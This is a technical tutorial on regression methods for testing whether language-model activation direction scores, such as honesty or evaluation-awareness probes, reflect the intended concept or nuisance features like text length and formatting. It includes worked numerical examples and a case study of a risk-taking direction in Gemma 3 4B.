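# Regression diagnostics for nuisance audits of activation projections

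## Direction scores and the nuisance variables that can drive them

A direction score measures how far a language model's internal state extends along a chosen direction as the model processes a text. Researchers pick the direction to stand for a concept such as honesty, refusal or positive sentiment, and take a high score as a sign that the concept is present. They use these scores to monitor models, compare them and choose where to intervene.

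The score can also depend on nuisance variables, which are properties of the text other than the concept. Length and the amount of formatting, such as headings and bullet points, are examples. If the honest answers in a dataset are longer than the dishonest ones, a direction derived from that dataset may respond to length, and a long lie will then look honest. A nuisance audit measures how much of the score these variables account for, usually with regression, which predicts one quantity from others and lets the auditor hold some of them fixed statistically.

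### From activations to a score

A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model holds an activation vector for every token, which is a list of often several thousand numbers. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) uses the common name "residual stream" for the sequence of these vectors that the layers process in turn.

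An audit needs one vector per text, so the auditor has to reduce the token vectors to one. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, average the vectors of all the tokens. *Representation Engineering* (2023), an early and influential work on reading concepts from activations, uses the last token's vector by default. Both methods give a single vector, h, at a single layer.

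To get a direction, a researcher collects texts in which the concept is present and texts in which it is absent, averages the activation vectors within each class, and subtracts one average from the other. Dividing the difference by its own size (its norm, written ‖d‖) gives a direction of unit size. The score of any text is then the dot product of its activation with that direction:

d = mean of h (concept present) − mean of h (concept absent)

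v = d / ‖d‖

S = h · v = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + h₃v₃ + …

*Selective Steering* (2026) sets out the first two steps in this form and describes the difference of means as the most established method. As an example with two-number activations, suppose the honest texts average (4, 3) and the dishonest texts average (1, −1). The difference is (3, 4), its norm is 5, and v is (0.6, 0.8). A new text with activation (2, 1) scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. The two class averages score 4.8 and −0.2, so the new text is a little below their midpoint. Scores are meaningful only when compared between texts on the same direction and layer.

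Researchers compute directions in different ways. Khan and colleagues built eight emotion directions, each the class mean for one emotion minus the average of the other seven class means, so every text in their study has eight scores. *Representation Engineering* mostly gets its direction from principal component analysis, which finds the line along which the differences between paired activations vary most, and then scores texts with the same dot product. It treats these scores as evidence of a correlation between activations and a concept, and requires experiments that manipulate the activations to support any causal conclusion.

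### How length and formatting get into a direction

A dataset for finding an honesty direction might pair the honest prompt "Honestly, I checked the figures twice and two of them are wrong, so please do not rely on the report yet" with the dishonest prompt "The report is fine." The first has 21 words and the second has four. If most pairs look like this, subtracting the class means cannot separate honesty from length. The same problem arises with formatting if the honest answers are bulleted lists and the dishonest ones are plain sentences.

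A simple linear picture shows where the length goes. Write C for the concept variable (the label or rating of honesty) and L for log length, and suppose that each of them adds its own vector, c and ℓ, to the activation:

h = h₀ + C c + L ℓ + noise

The difference of class means is then

d = (difference in average C) × c + (difference in average L) × ℓ + noise

More prompt pairs reduce the noise but not the length term, which disappears only if the two classes have the same average length. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) contains the same algebra for a different pair of attributes, whether an answer is correct and whether the model judges it correct. The contrast between answers with both attributes and answers with neither is exactly the sum of the two separate directions.

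Substituting the activation into the score formula gives S = constant + C (c · v) + L (ℓ · v) + noise, so length affects the score whenever ℓ · v is not zero. Balanced prompts do not quite guarantee that it is zero, since c and ℓ may overlap inside the model. Even for a perfect direction, S will correlate with L if the honest texts being scored are longer. If the linear formula holds, regressing S on both C and L can distinguish this harmless correlation from an effect of length itself. The regression cannot show whether that effect comes from unbalanced prompts or from the model representing length and honesty in overlapping directions.

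The standard way to control for nuisance variables is to match the prompts. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) used pairs that repeat the same multiple-choice question and differ only in the final answer letter, A or B, so that everything the two prompts share should cancel. Length cancels exactly in such a pair, but the letter does not, and they found that the activations always separate by letter, whatever else they separate by. For datasets with Yes and No answers, *TopoSteer* (2026) models each paired difference as a shared context (which drops out), plus or minus an answer-token vector, plus a behaviour vector. The answer-token part averages to zero only if "Yes" is the positive answer in exactly half of the pairs. *TopoSteer* presents this decomposition, which the design suggests, as an assumption.

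A small mismatch between prompts can outweigh the intended contrast, as a difference in capitalisation on the first token did in *Contrastive Projection* (2026). The cause was the token's position, so any other difference on that token would have had the same effect. This is a reason to match prompts everywhere except at the target, and to put the target several tokens after the start.

Published datasets often fall well short of this. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) measured how well surface features alone separate the two classes of texts commonly used to score directions. On a standard set of harmful and harmless instructions, used for refusal, length alone reached an AUROC of 0.799. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive text ranks above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance. Length reached 0.595 on a set for evaluation awareness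 (whether a model registers that it is being tested). A classifier using counts of 725 words reached 0.993 on both sets. Unlike a difference-of-means direction, that classifier uses the labels, so these results do not show that the directions work by counting words, but they do show that a high score on these sets is weak evidence for anything deeper than wording.

Noël also held the task text fixed and changed only the framing around it. Two directions computed from the same framing, each using a separate half of the items, had a cosine of 0.9995 (1 means the same direction, 0 means a right angle). Directions from different framings of the same concept had a cosine of 0.3749. So the incidental phrasing of the prompts strongly affected the direction, even though there was very little sampling error.

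*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) gives a clear example of a probe detecting formatting instead of the intended concept. Devbunova trained the probe, a classifier that learns a direction from labelled activations, to tell benchmark questions from ordinary user prompts. The benchmark questions were longer at first, with a median of 248 characters against 113, so Devbunova matched the two length distributions before training. The probe was almost perfect on the two kinds of prompt it had learned from. But when Devbunova rewrote ordinary user prompts in benchmark format, with multiple-choice options or as structured word problems, the probe labelled 94.5% of them as evaluation, so matching on length had not removed the effect of format. Rewriting prompts in an academic tone without changing their structure had practically no effect. When each format occurred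 in both classes of the training data, the error on the rewritten prompts fell to 7.2%. The study covers one model of modest size and uses first turns from a dialogue dataset as a stand-in for conversational evaluations, so the 7.2% deserves some caution, but these limits do not easily explain the 94.5%.

### Correlation, regression, residuals and R²

A correlation describes how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relation. It runs from −1 to 1, and it does not depend on the units:

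r = Σ(X − X̄)(Y − Ȳ) / √[ Σ(X − X̄)² × Σ(Y − Ȳ)² ]

X̄ and Ȳ are the averages, and the sums run over texts. If C is a yes/no label, the formula works with C coded as 0 and 1.

Regression handles several variables at once. For the score, with the concept and log length as predictors, it takes the form

Ŝ = a + b₁C + b₂L

where Ŝ is the predicted score. Least squares picks the values of a, b₁ and b₂ that make the sum of squared prediction errors, Σ(S − Ŝ)², as small as possible. The number b₁ is the change in predicted score for one more unit of C among texts with the same L. This is what it means to hold length fixed statistically, or to adjust for it: nobody has edited any text to a common length, and the comparison rests on the fitted line.

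The residual of a text is S − Ŝ, its score minus the predicted score. Suppose the regression on length alone gives Ŝ = 0.5 + 0.4L. A text of 150 tokens has L = ln 150 ≈ 5, so its predicted score is about 2.5. If it scores 3.1, its residual is about 0.6, which is the part of the score that length does not account for. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) applies the same step to data in which each observation pairs a dataset with a layer. It regresses each variable on dataset or layer and compares only the residuals.

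R² is the share of the variance of the score that a regression explains:

R² = 1 − Σ(S − Ŝ)² / Σ(S − S̄)²

R² is 0 when the predictors are no better than guessing the average score for every text, and 1 when they predict every score exactly. With a single predictor, it equals the squared correlation between that predictor and the score. Adding a predictor can never lower R² on the data used to fit the regression, even if the predictor is pure noise.

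### The two questions of an audit

An audit measures how much of the score the nuisance variables explain and tests whether the score still varies with the concept when those variables are held fixed. People often treat these as the same question, but a bad result on one does not determine the result on the other.

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) shows a direction that does respectably on the second question in a dataset with an obvious length problem. The direction, a difference of means, was meant to detect specious methodology in source material. Length alone separated the classes with an AUROC of 0.81 when the data from three domains were pooled, though that pooled figure hides a range from 0.49 (chance) in one domain to 0.94 in another. The direction itself reached 0.92 when tested across domains. After a regression had located a length direction in the activations and the researchers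 had projected it out, the figure was 0.79. So some of the separation went with length, and a good deal survived. (The 0.81 comes from tests within domains and the 0.79 from tests across them, so the two are not directly comparable.)

A probe's correlation with its target can also survive controlling for a nuisance variable. *Verifiable but Not Predictable* (2026) concerns probes that estimate the number of propositions in a text from its embedding, a vector that represents the whole text. Token count alone correlated 0.81 with the target, better than two of the three probes. With token count held fixed, the probes kept correlations of 0.40 to 0.49, while older rule-based measures of propositional content fell to zero or below, which indicates that they had been tracking length. The raw correlations alone would not have shown that the probes carried information beyond token count.

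Both questions need scores from held-out texts, which the researcher did not use to build the direction, choose the layer or choose the nuisance variables. Otherwise part of the separation is an artefact, because a direction fits chance features of the texts used to build it. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built each direction from 250 samples and evaluated it on 500 others. Khan and colleagues built directions on one part of an emotion dataset, chose the layer by performance on held-out emotion texts and a second emotion dataset, and then turned to sentiment, whose labels had played no part in the choice of layer.

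The choice of layer is the easiest step to overlook. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) looks for signs of correct answers in activations. Its follow-up experiments divided the data into five folds, kept all attempts at a problem in the same fold, and scored each fold with a direction computed from the other four. However, the headline figure is the best result over all layers, and the same scores were used to pick the best layer. The paper states this openly, but the figure is probably still somewhat too high.

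Testing on held-out texts does not remove a nuisance problem. If the honest texts in a collection are longer, the held-out honest texts will be longer too, and the score will still track length. Noël's 0.993 came from words in held-out texts.

### A constructed example

This example uses invented numbers for a large collection of held-out texts. Each text has a direction score S, a concept rating C, a log length L and an amount of formatting F. The correlations are specified exactly, so there is no sampling error.

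| | C | L | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | .60 | .55 | .50 |
| C | | .50 | .40 |
| L | | | .80 |

This direction's score correlates .60 with the concept, but almost as strongly with length. Texts high in the concept also tend to be longer, and long texts tend to be heavily formatted, so the .60 correlation alone doesn't show that the direction measures the concept.

Three predictors allow seven regressions, and the correlations determine the R² of each one.

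| Predictors of S | R² |
|---|---|
| C | .360 |
| L | .3025 |
| F | .250 |
| C + L | .443 |
| C + F | .440 |
| L + F | .3125 |
| C + L + F | .453 |

The first three are squared correlations, for example .60² = .360. For C + L, put every variable on a standard scale, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Least squares then requires the two weights, β_C and β_L, to satisfy

β_C + .50 β_L = .60

.50 β_C + β_L = .55

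The .50 is the correlation between C and L, and the right-hand sides are the correlations of each predictor with S. The second equation gives β_L = .55 − .50 β_C. Substituting this into the first gives .75 β_C = .325, so β_C = .433 and β_L = .333. With standardized variables, R² is the sum of each weight times its predictor's correlation with S, which here is .433 × .60 + .333 × .55 = .260 + .183 = .443. The full regression works the same way with three equations, and gives weights of .433 for C, .200 for L and .167 for F, with an R² of .453.

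On the first audit question, length and formatting together explain .3125 of the variance of the score (row L + F). Formatting explains .250 by itself but adds only .010 to what length already explains, because the two correlate at .80. On the second question, the score still follows the concept at a fixed length and amount of formatting, though less closely than the raw correlation suggested. Adding C to the two nuisance variables raises R² from .3125 to .453, and the weight on C is .433, compared with .60 when C is the only predictor.

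## Partial and semi-partial correlation

The adjusted weight of .433 on the concept is a slope, while adjusted correlations measure how closely the scores follow that slope.

The partial correlation of S and C given L is the correlation between the residuals from regressing S on L and C on L. The semi-partial correlation removes L from only one of the two variables, usually C. Unless stated otherwise, the term below means the correlation between the original score S and the residual of the concept C. *George Udny Yule and the Interpretation of Regression Betas* (Corielli, 2025) traces the partial correlation back at least to Karl Pearson in 1896. The earliest use of the name "semi partial correlation" that Corielli found dates from 1930.

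### The formula for one nuisance variable

Put S, C and L on a standard scale again. The slope of a regression on one standardized predictor equals the correlation, so the residuals are

e_S = S − r_SL L

e_C = C − r_CL L

Multiplying these out and averaging over texts gives their covariance:

cov(e_S, e_C) = r_SC − r_SL r_CL − r_SL r_CL + r_SL r_CL = r_SC − r_SL r_CL

The variances of the residuals are 1 − r_SL² and 1 − r_CL². Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives the partial correlation, and dividing it by the standard deviation of e_C alone gives the semi-partial:

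partial = (r_SC − r_SL r_CL) / √[(1 − r_SL²)(1 − r_CL²)]

semi-partial = (r_SC − r_SL r_CL) / √(1 − r_CL²)

The numerator is the raw correlation minus the product of the two variables' correlations with length. In the example it is .60 − .55 × .50 = .325. The partial correlation is .325 / .723 = .449, and the semi-partial correlation is .325 / .866 = .375.

### Several nuisance variables

With more than one nuisance variable the auditor runs two regressions and then a correlation:

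1. Regress S on all the nuisance variables and keep the residuals.
2. Regress C on the same variables and keep the residuals.
3. Correlate the two sets of residuals.

This works for a yes/no label too.

If the third step is a regression instead of a correlation, its slope equals the weight on C in the full regression, .433 in the example. Yule proved this in 1907, after about a decade of trying to define what it means to keep other things constant, and Corielli treats the proof as the origin of the modern reading of regression weights. Economists usually credit Frisch and Waugh, who showed in 1933 that removing the time trend from each series before the regression gives the same weights as including time as a predictor. Lovell extended the result to any set of control variables in 1963. The same equivalence holds for auditors deciding whether to "clean" the scores first or include length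 as a covariate.

Ding (2024) points out in *Linear Model and Extensions* that the predictor must be residualized, while residualizing the outcome is optional. If an auditor subtracts the effect of length from the scores and then regresses them on the raw concept rating, the slope is .325 instead of .433, because the rating still contains its own length component. Publishing length-corrected scores for others to compare with the original labels invites this error, which makes the concept look weaker than it is.

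For the example with both L and F, the one-variable formula can be applied twice. It takes the three partial correlations given L and uses them as if they were raw correlations:

r_SC·LF = (r_SC·L − r_SF·L r_CF·L) / √[(1 − r_SF·L²)(1 − r_CF·L²)]

Here r_CF·L is zero, since .40 − .50 × .80 = 0, and r_SF·L is .120. The result is .449 / √(1 − .0143) = .453. (The full regression also has an R² of .453, which is a coincidence.)

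Controlling for formatting as well as length raises the partial correlation slightly. Formatting has no linear relation to the concept once length is fixed, so removing it only takes some unrelated variation out of the score. An added control does not have to shrink the association, though people tend to expect it to.

| Controlling for | L | L and F |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on C in the regression | .433 | .433 |
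| Semi-partial, nuisances removed from C | .375 | .375 |
| Semi-partial, nuisances removed from S | .389 | .392 |
| Partial | .449 | .453 |

These quantities all share a numerator, so they always have the same sign and reach zero together. A single test of whether the weight on C is zero therefore works for all of them. This is useful because the software is disputed. Kim (2015), in *ppcor*, gave a general matrix formula for the semi-partial correlation with several controls, but Britto, in *Letter to the editor*, objected that Kim's test statistic disagrees with the one in a standard textbook.

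Significance tests on residuals need one correction, because software given two columns of residuals does not account for the nuisance variables already fitted and so overstates the residual degrees of freedom. *The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors* (2020) gives the exact conversion, which Lovell had already pointed out. With 40 texts and ten nuisance variables, the usual standard error computed from residuals is about 14% too small.

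### Two denominators

Adding C to the regression on length raises R² by .443 − .3025 = .141. The squared semi-partial is this gain as a share of all the variance in the score, .141 / 1. The squared partial is the gain as a share of the variance that length left unexplained, .141 / .6975 = .202. The partial is therefore always at least as large as the semi-partial in absolute value.

The partial correlation addresses the second audit question, whether the score still follows the concept when the nuisance variables are held fixed. The squared semi-partial correlation is relevant to the first question because it is on the same scale as the share of the score's variance that the nuisance variables explain. For length, the semi-partial correlation of S with the part of L unrelated to C is .289, so length explains .083 of the score's total variance beyond what the concept explains.

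The partial and semi-partial correlations can differ widely. Take a direction whose score correlates .95 with length and .20 with the concept, in a dataset where length and concept are uncorrelated. The partial correlation is .20 / √(1 − .9025) = .64, which suggests that the score tracks the concept fairly well. The semi-partial correlation is .20, so the concept explains 4% of the score's variance. If the auditor plans to compare texts of equal length, or to subtract the effect of length before using the score, .64 is the relevant figure. If a monitor will apply one threshold to the raw score of every text, it will mostly sort texts by length, and .64 greatly overstates how well the score detects the concept.

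Reports should say whether they use the partial or semi-partial R², because R packages differ in which one they compute. Among the packages listed in *partR2*, a paper on software for dividing up explained variance, rockchalk computes the semi-partial R², while others, such as asbio and rr2, compute the partial R².

### Residualizing activations or scores

A cautious auditor might want to remove length from the activations themselves, coordinate by coordinate, before projecting onto the direction. For a fixed direction this is wasted effort. Let A be the table of activations, with one row per text and one column per coordinate, and let N be the table of nuisance variables with an added column of ones. The matrix M = I − N(NᵀN)⁻¹Nᵀ turns any column of data into its residuals from a regression on N. The scores are s = Av, and so

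(MA)v = M(Av)

= Ms

The left side residualizes several thousand coordinates and then projects, while the right side projects first and then residualizes a single column of scores. The two sides are exactly equal for every text because both operations are linear and matrix multiplication is associative.

The identity holds only if both sides use the same v and the same nuisance regression, fitted on the same texts. An auditor who residualizes the activations and then computes a new difference of means gets a new direction, so the scores will change. The identity also fails for cosine similarities, which divide each activation by its own norm, because the norm is not a linear function of the activation.

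Residualizing also differs from erasing a length direction, which *Trust, but Don't Verify* does. Erasing a unit direction u replaces h with h − (h · u)u, which changes the score to S − (h · u)(u · v). The amount subtracted depends on the activation's component along u, not on the text's actual length. If the model represents anything else along u, erasure removes that too, including part of the concept if the concept and length directions overlap.

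### When adjustment reverses the sign

Suppose a score correlates .10 with the concept and .50 with length, and the concept correlates .60 with length. The part running through length is .50 × .60 = .30, which is more than the whole raw correlation. The partial correlation is

(.10 − .30) / √(.75 × .64) = −.20 / .693 = −.29

Among texts of the same length, those with more of the concept score lower. The raw correlation of .10 is positive only because texts high in the concept tend to be long and long texts tend to score high. A researcher who saw only the raw correlation would conclude that the direction is weak but has the correct sign.

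Adjustment can also reverse the sign of a larger raw correlation. *Revisiting Simpson's Paradox* (2016) contains an example in which a correlation of .5 becomes a regression weight of −.167 after adjustment for a third variable that correlates .7 with the outcome and .8 with the predictor. A positive raw correlation reverses exactly when the product of the other two correlations exceeds it. Neither of those correlations can exceed 1 in absolute value, so a single nuisance variable can reverse the sign only if its correlations with the score and with the concept are both larger in absolute value than the raw correlation. In the constructed example, length correlates .55 with S and .50 with C, both below the raw correlation of .60, so adjusting for length could not have reversed the sign.

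A reversal does not settle which number to believe. Ding warns against taking the phrase "other things equal" too seriously, because the theorem is pure algebra, which cannot hold a variable constant. The −.29 describes a comparison among texts that happen to have similar lengths. Whether that is the right comparison depends on whether length is a nuisance, which is a question about the texts and the concept.

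### Zero partial correlation, and ranks

If S, C and the nuisance variables are jointly normal, a partial correlation of zero means that S and C are conditionally independent, so the concept gives no further information about the score once the nuisance variables are known. Without joint normality, this inference can fail. For example, let C = L + e and S = L + e², where L is length and e is independent of L and symmetric around zero. Regressing C and S on L leaves residuals of e and e² minus its mean, which are uncorrelated. Yet for texts of known length, C determines S completely, and texts with either unusually much or unusually little of the concept for their length score high. A curved effect of length can also leave a nonzero partial correlation between a score and a concept that are conditionally independent.

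Direction scores are rarely jointly normal. A yes/no label cannot be normal, and a correlation of zero with one means only that the average adjusted score is the same in both classes, though the spread may still differ.

A rank-based version helps with some of these problems. The auditor replaces each variable with its ranks and repeats the procedure, which is equivalent to using Spearman correlations in the formulas above. This makes sense when the relations are monotonic but nonlinear, when a few extreme texts dominate the ordinary correlation, or when the concept rating is on a 1-to-5 scale whose steps may not be equal. The auditor also doesn't have to choose between length and log length, because they have the same ranks. Using ranks when they aren't needed changes the result little. If the variables in the constructed example were jointly normal, the rank version would give .438 instead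 of .449. Ranks do not help with the e² example, however, because that relation falls and then rises.

### A "realization" direction in Gemma 3 4B

Adjustment made a large difference in a study of risk-taking. In experiments, people tend to take more risk after a paper loss, one they have not yet settled, and less after a loss they have settled. Behavioural economists call this the realization effect. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, tested whether language models reproduce it, and whether a direction inside Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model, distinguishes unsettled outcomes from settled ones.

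Twenty-five models first read short scenarios and were asked for two integers, a wager from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk preference from 1 to 5. Their answers changed with the framing, but not in the way people's do. For instance, the models wagered more after larger realized losses, whereas people wager less.

The direction comes from matched pairs of prompts, one with an outcome that is still open (paper) and one with an outcome that is already closed (realized), across settings such as casinos, investments, budgets and academic projects. It is the average layer 18 activation of the realized prompts minus that of the paper prompts, computed on 756 pairs and then frozen. The test was whether the realized prompt had the higher projection in other pairs, where chance is 50%.

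| Pairs | Number | Realized prompt scores higher | Mean difference in projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used to build the direction | 756 | 89.2% | 417 |
| Validation | 756 | 91.1% | 413 |
| Prompts asking for a wager and risk choice | 324 | 80.6% | 137 |
| Written by DeepSeek, like the building set | 28 | 92.9% | 444 |
| Written by DeepSeek, wager and risk | 12 | 75.0% | 123 |

The direction predicts realization status well on prompts that were not used to build it, but the gap shrinks by two thirds on the prompts where the model has to make a choice.

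Walsh and Barkett then tested whether the projection predicts the choice. In the raw data, a projection one standard deviation higher was associated with a wager 84.44 CHF larger (p < 10⁻⁵). When they controlled for pair role, domain, whether the outcome was a gain or a loss, the amount, and the source of the prompt, the coefficient fell to 5.21 CHF (p = .776). That p-value implies a standard error of about 18 CHF, so the adjusted data rule out an effect near 84 CHF but not a modest effect in either direction.

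Walsh and Barkett concluded that the raw association reflects the structure of the prompts, which is convincing for the wager but less so for the risk preference. The risk preference coefficient was 0.136 before adjustment (p = .021) and 0.134 after (p = .053), so adjustment hardly changed the estimate and mainly made it less certain. The meaning of the adjusted wager figure, 5.21, also depends on "pair role", which they do not define. If it marks which prompt of the pair is the realized one, they adjusted for the concept itself. The 5.21 would then measure the association between projection and wager among prompts with the same realization status, and the controls would have removed any effect of the status itself.

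To test causation, they added the normalized direction to the activation at the final token while the model answered the 648 wager and risk prompts. They used strengths of −50, 50, 75, 100 and 150 and compared each answer with the unsteered answer to the same prompt. If the direction controlled risk-taking, positive and negative steering should have had opposite effects, but the average wager rose by 7 to 15 CHF at every strength, including 11.80 CHF at −50. The median change was always zero, and the risk preference changed by no more than 0.1 points.

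The null result is limited to one model, one layer and one token position, and only about three quarters of the prompts yielded usable pairs of answers. Steering had a small effect in a side test where the model labelled scenarios as paper or realized. The share of "realized" answers went from 14.0% to 19.8% at +100 and to 12.0% at −100. That test is weak evidence either way, because it used a direction built from all the pairs and some of its prompts contained the instructions twice. Still, there is good reason not to read the raw 84.44 CHF as an effect of the representation when a direction separates the two kinds of prompt in about 90% of validation pairs but steering along it barely changes the choice.

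### Covariates or differences within pairs

Walsh and Barkett also removed prompt structure by taking differences within matched pairs. For each pair, they subtracted the paper prompt's value from the realized prompt's for the projection, the wager, and the risk preference. The difference in projection had a correlation of .072 with the difference in wager and .001 with the difference in risk preference.

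Differencing is a form of adjustment. Ding shows that giving every group its own 0/1 indicator in a regression is equivalent to subtracting the group's mean from each variable. In a group of two, this leaves each text with plus or minus half of the difference. Correlating the differences also subtracts the average difference over all pairs, which has the same effect as adding an indicator for the realized prompt. The .072 is therefore a partial correlation between projection and wager, with the pair and the realization status held fixed. It measures whether pairs with a larger gap in projection have a larger gap in wager, but not whether realized prompts as a group lead to different wagers, because the average gap has been subtracted.

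Pairing removes the effects of everything the two prompts share, including variables nobody measured. Topic, amount of money and author all cancel, even if their effects are nonlinear. Covariates remove only the effects of variables the auditor has measured, and only in the form the regression assumes. But differencing does not remove the effects of nuisance variables that differ within a pair, such as length or the final answer token. It also discards all the variation between pairs. If the remaining variation is small compared with the noise in the projections and the answers, a real link will look weak.

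Auditors can adjust for length in paired texts by regressing the difference in score on the differences in concept rating and length. This works only if the length difference varies from pair to pair. If every honest text is 17 words longer than its dishonest partner, honesty and length always change together within pairs, and no adjustment can separate their effects. The auditor has to write some pairs in which the honest text is shorter.

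## Splitting explained variance by order of entry

In the constructed example, regressing the score on the concept, length and formatting gives an R² of .453. An auditor will often want to divide this R² between the concept and the nuisance variables. If the predictors were uncorrelated, each one's share would be its squared correlation with the score, and the shares would add up to R². Here the predictors are correlated, and their squared correlations add up to .9125, about twice the R².

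### Hierarchical regression

Hierarchical regression divides R² by adding the predictors in a chosen order. The auditor starts with one block (a variable, or several that go in together), adds the next, and credits each block with the rise in R² that follows. *Advanced Statistics*, an online textbook, also calls this incremental partitioning of variance. With the concept as one block and the nuisance variables as the other, there are two possible orders:

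| Order of entry | Credit to L and F | Credit to C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuisances, then concept | .3125 | .141 | .453 |
| Concept, then nuisances | .093 | .360 | .453 |

Both rows end in the same regression, with the same weights and predictions. But length and formatting seem to explain more than twice as much as the concept when they enter first, and when the concept enters first, it seems to explain almost four times as much as they do. The spread is even wider when the variables enter one at a time. Length gets .3025 if it enters first, .083 after the concept, .0625 after formatting and .013 if it enters last.

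Significance tests do not help to choose an order. The usual test for the last block compares its gain with the variance that the full regression leaves unexplained:

F = (gain / number of variables in the block) / [(1 − R²) / (n − k − 1)]

Here n is the number of texts and k the number of predictors in the full regression. With 100 texts and exactly these correlations, F would be 24.7 for the concept entered last and 8.2 for the two nuisance variables entered last. The 5% thresholds are about 3.9 and 3.1, respectively, so each block would explain significant variance beyond what the other explains.

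*Advanced Statistics* also cites a warning from Pedhazur (1997) against reading a gain in R² as a variable's "independent contribution". The gain depends on which variables were already in the regression, so a reader needs to know the order of entry to interpret it.

Two other methods have similar names but don't involve entering blocks in a chosen order. Hierarchical partitioning, which Chevan and Sutherland introduced under that name in 1991, averages a variable's gains over all possible orders (Grömping, 2007, *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition*). Multilevel models, which many textbooks call hierarchical linear models, are for grouped data, such as thirty prompt templates with twenty texts each, and let every group have its own average.

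### What an order assumes about causes

The two orders assign .219 of the score's variance (.360 − .141, and also .3125 − .093) to different blocks. The block entered first gets all of it, so choosing an order amounts to a claim about where this variance comes from.

Entering the nuisances first makes sense if length and formatting influence the concept variable. Suppose human raters read finished answers and tend to rate longer ones as more honest. Length is set before the rating, so the variance that both could explain should be credited to length. Entering the concept first makes sense if the concept influences the nuisances. Suppose a researcher instructs a model to answer honestly or deceptively, and the honest answers are longer because they include explanations. Length is then a consequence of honesty, so the concept should get credit for the part of the score that it affects through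 length.

Lewis-Beck recommended judging a variable's importance from an explicit causal model, because ordinary regression does not distinguish indirect effects from spurious association. In the constructed example, the concept's raw correlation with the score is .600 and its weight in the full regression is .433. The difference of .167 consists of .50 × .200 = .100 through length and .40 × .167 = .067 through formatting. If the concept causes length and formatting, and nothing else links them, the .167 is an indirect effect of the concept. If length and formatting cause the concept, the .167 is spurious, even though the correlations are the same.

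Grömping makes the same point with two diagrams for three predictors. In the first, X₁ influences the other two predictors and the outcome. In the second, X₂ has that role, and X₁ is one of the predictors it influences. If the direct arrow from X₁ to the outcome is removed, the weight on X₁ is zero in both diagrams. In the first, X₁ still affects the outcome through the other predictors and should get some credit. In the second, a share of zero for X₁ is reasonable. Both diagrams imply the same regression equation, so the auditor has to choose between them using knowledge of how the texts and labels were produced.

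Sometimes neither order is right. If a dataset takes its honest texts from an encyclopaedia and its dishonest ones from chat logs, the source determines honesty, length and formatting together, and there is no reason to assign the shared .219 to either block. The variance each block adds when entered last (.141 and .093) doesn't depend on the causal order, but its interpretation does. An auditor who only wants to test whether the concept adds anything can enter the nuisances first, as long as the report doesn't then describe the .3125 as the effect of length and formatting.

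### Unique and shared variance

Commonality analysis avoids the choice by giving the disputed variance a part of its own. A block's unique variance is the drop in R² when the auditor removes that block from the full regression. Shared variance is explained variance that regression cannot credit to one block rather than the other. For the two blocks in the example, the parts are:

concept only = R²(C, L, F) − R²(L, F) = .453 − .3125 = .141

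nuisances only = R²(C, L, F) − R²(C) = .453 − .360 = .093

shared = R²(C) + R²(L, F) − R²(C, L, F) = .360 + .3125 − .453 = .219

unexplained = 1 − R²(C, L, F) = .547

The term "shared" can mislead because it means only that either block could have predicted this part of the score's variance. That would also be true if the direction responded only to length and the concept was correlated with length.

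Nathans, Oswald and Nimon (2012), in *Interpreting Multiple Linear Regression*, date the method to the 1960s and describe the version that treats every variable separately. This version splits the explained variance into one part for each variable alone and one for each combination of variables, so p predictors give 2ᵖ − 1 parts, or seven for three predictors. In the table, CF is the R² of the regression on C and F, and so on.

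| Part | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| C only | CLF − LF | .141 |
| L only | CLF − CF | .013 |
| F only | CLF − CL | .010 |
| C and L | CF + LF − F − CLF | .050 |
| C and F | CL + LF − L − CLF | .000 |
| L and F | CL + CF − C − CLF | .070 |
| C, L and F | C + L + F − CL − CF − LF + CLF | .170 |

The seven parts sum to .453, apart from rounding, and the parts that involve the concept sum to its squared correlation of .360. The part for C and F is zero because the concept and formatting are uncorrelated at a fixed length, so whatever they have in common also involves length.

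Removing both length and formatting lowers explained variance by .093, although their unique variances are only .013 and .010. The remaining .070 is variance they share with each other, which either one can explain when the other is removed. An auditor who looks only at the rows for single variables might therefore conclude that nuisances hardly matter. For an audit, the block figures are usually the ones to report, and the seven parts help to explain them. Nathans and colleagues acknowledge that parts shared among many variables can be hard to interpret, and with ten predictors there are 1,023 parts.

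### Negative shared variance

The parts are differences between R² values, so a shared part can be negative. With two predictors, this happens when the regression on both explains more variance than the sum of what each explains alone, which statisticians call suppression.

The shared part can be negative when two predictors mask each other. Suppose the score correlates .40 with the concept and .40 with length, but honest texts tend to be shorter, so the concept and length correlate −.30. Each predictor alone has an R² of .16, and together they reach .457, so the shared part is .32 − .457 = −.137. Honest texts score higher because they are honest but lower because they are short, so each raw correlation understates the relation found when the regression includes both variables.

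A nuisance variable that contaminates the concept rating has the same effect. Suppose the direction does not respond to formatting, but raters give higher honesty ratings to neatly formatted answers. The score might then correlate .50 with the rating and zero with formatting, while the rating and formatting correlate .50. The regression on both has an R² of .333, compared with .25 for the rating alone. Formatting gets a weight of −.333 and a unique variance of .083, and the shared part is −.083. An auditor could easily take the .083 as evidence that the direction responds to formatting, but it arises because including formatting in the regression corrects for the raters' bias.

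The sign reversal in the discussion of partial correlation, where a raw correlation of .10 became a partial correlation of −.29, also has a negative shared part. The concept and length explain .01 and .25 of the variance separately and .3125 together, so the shared part is −.0525. *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither* classes this kind of reversal as suppression. In all these cases the concept's unique variance is larger than its squared raw correlation, which an auditor can easily check.

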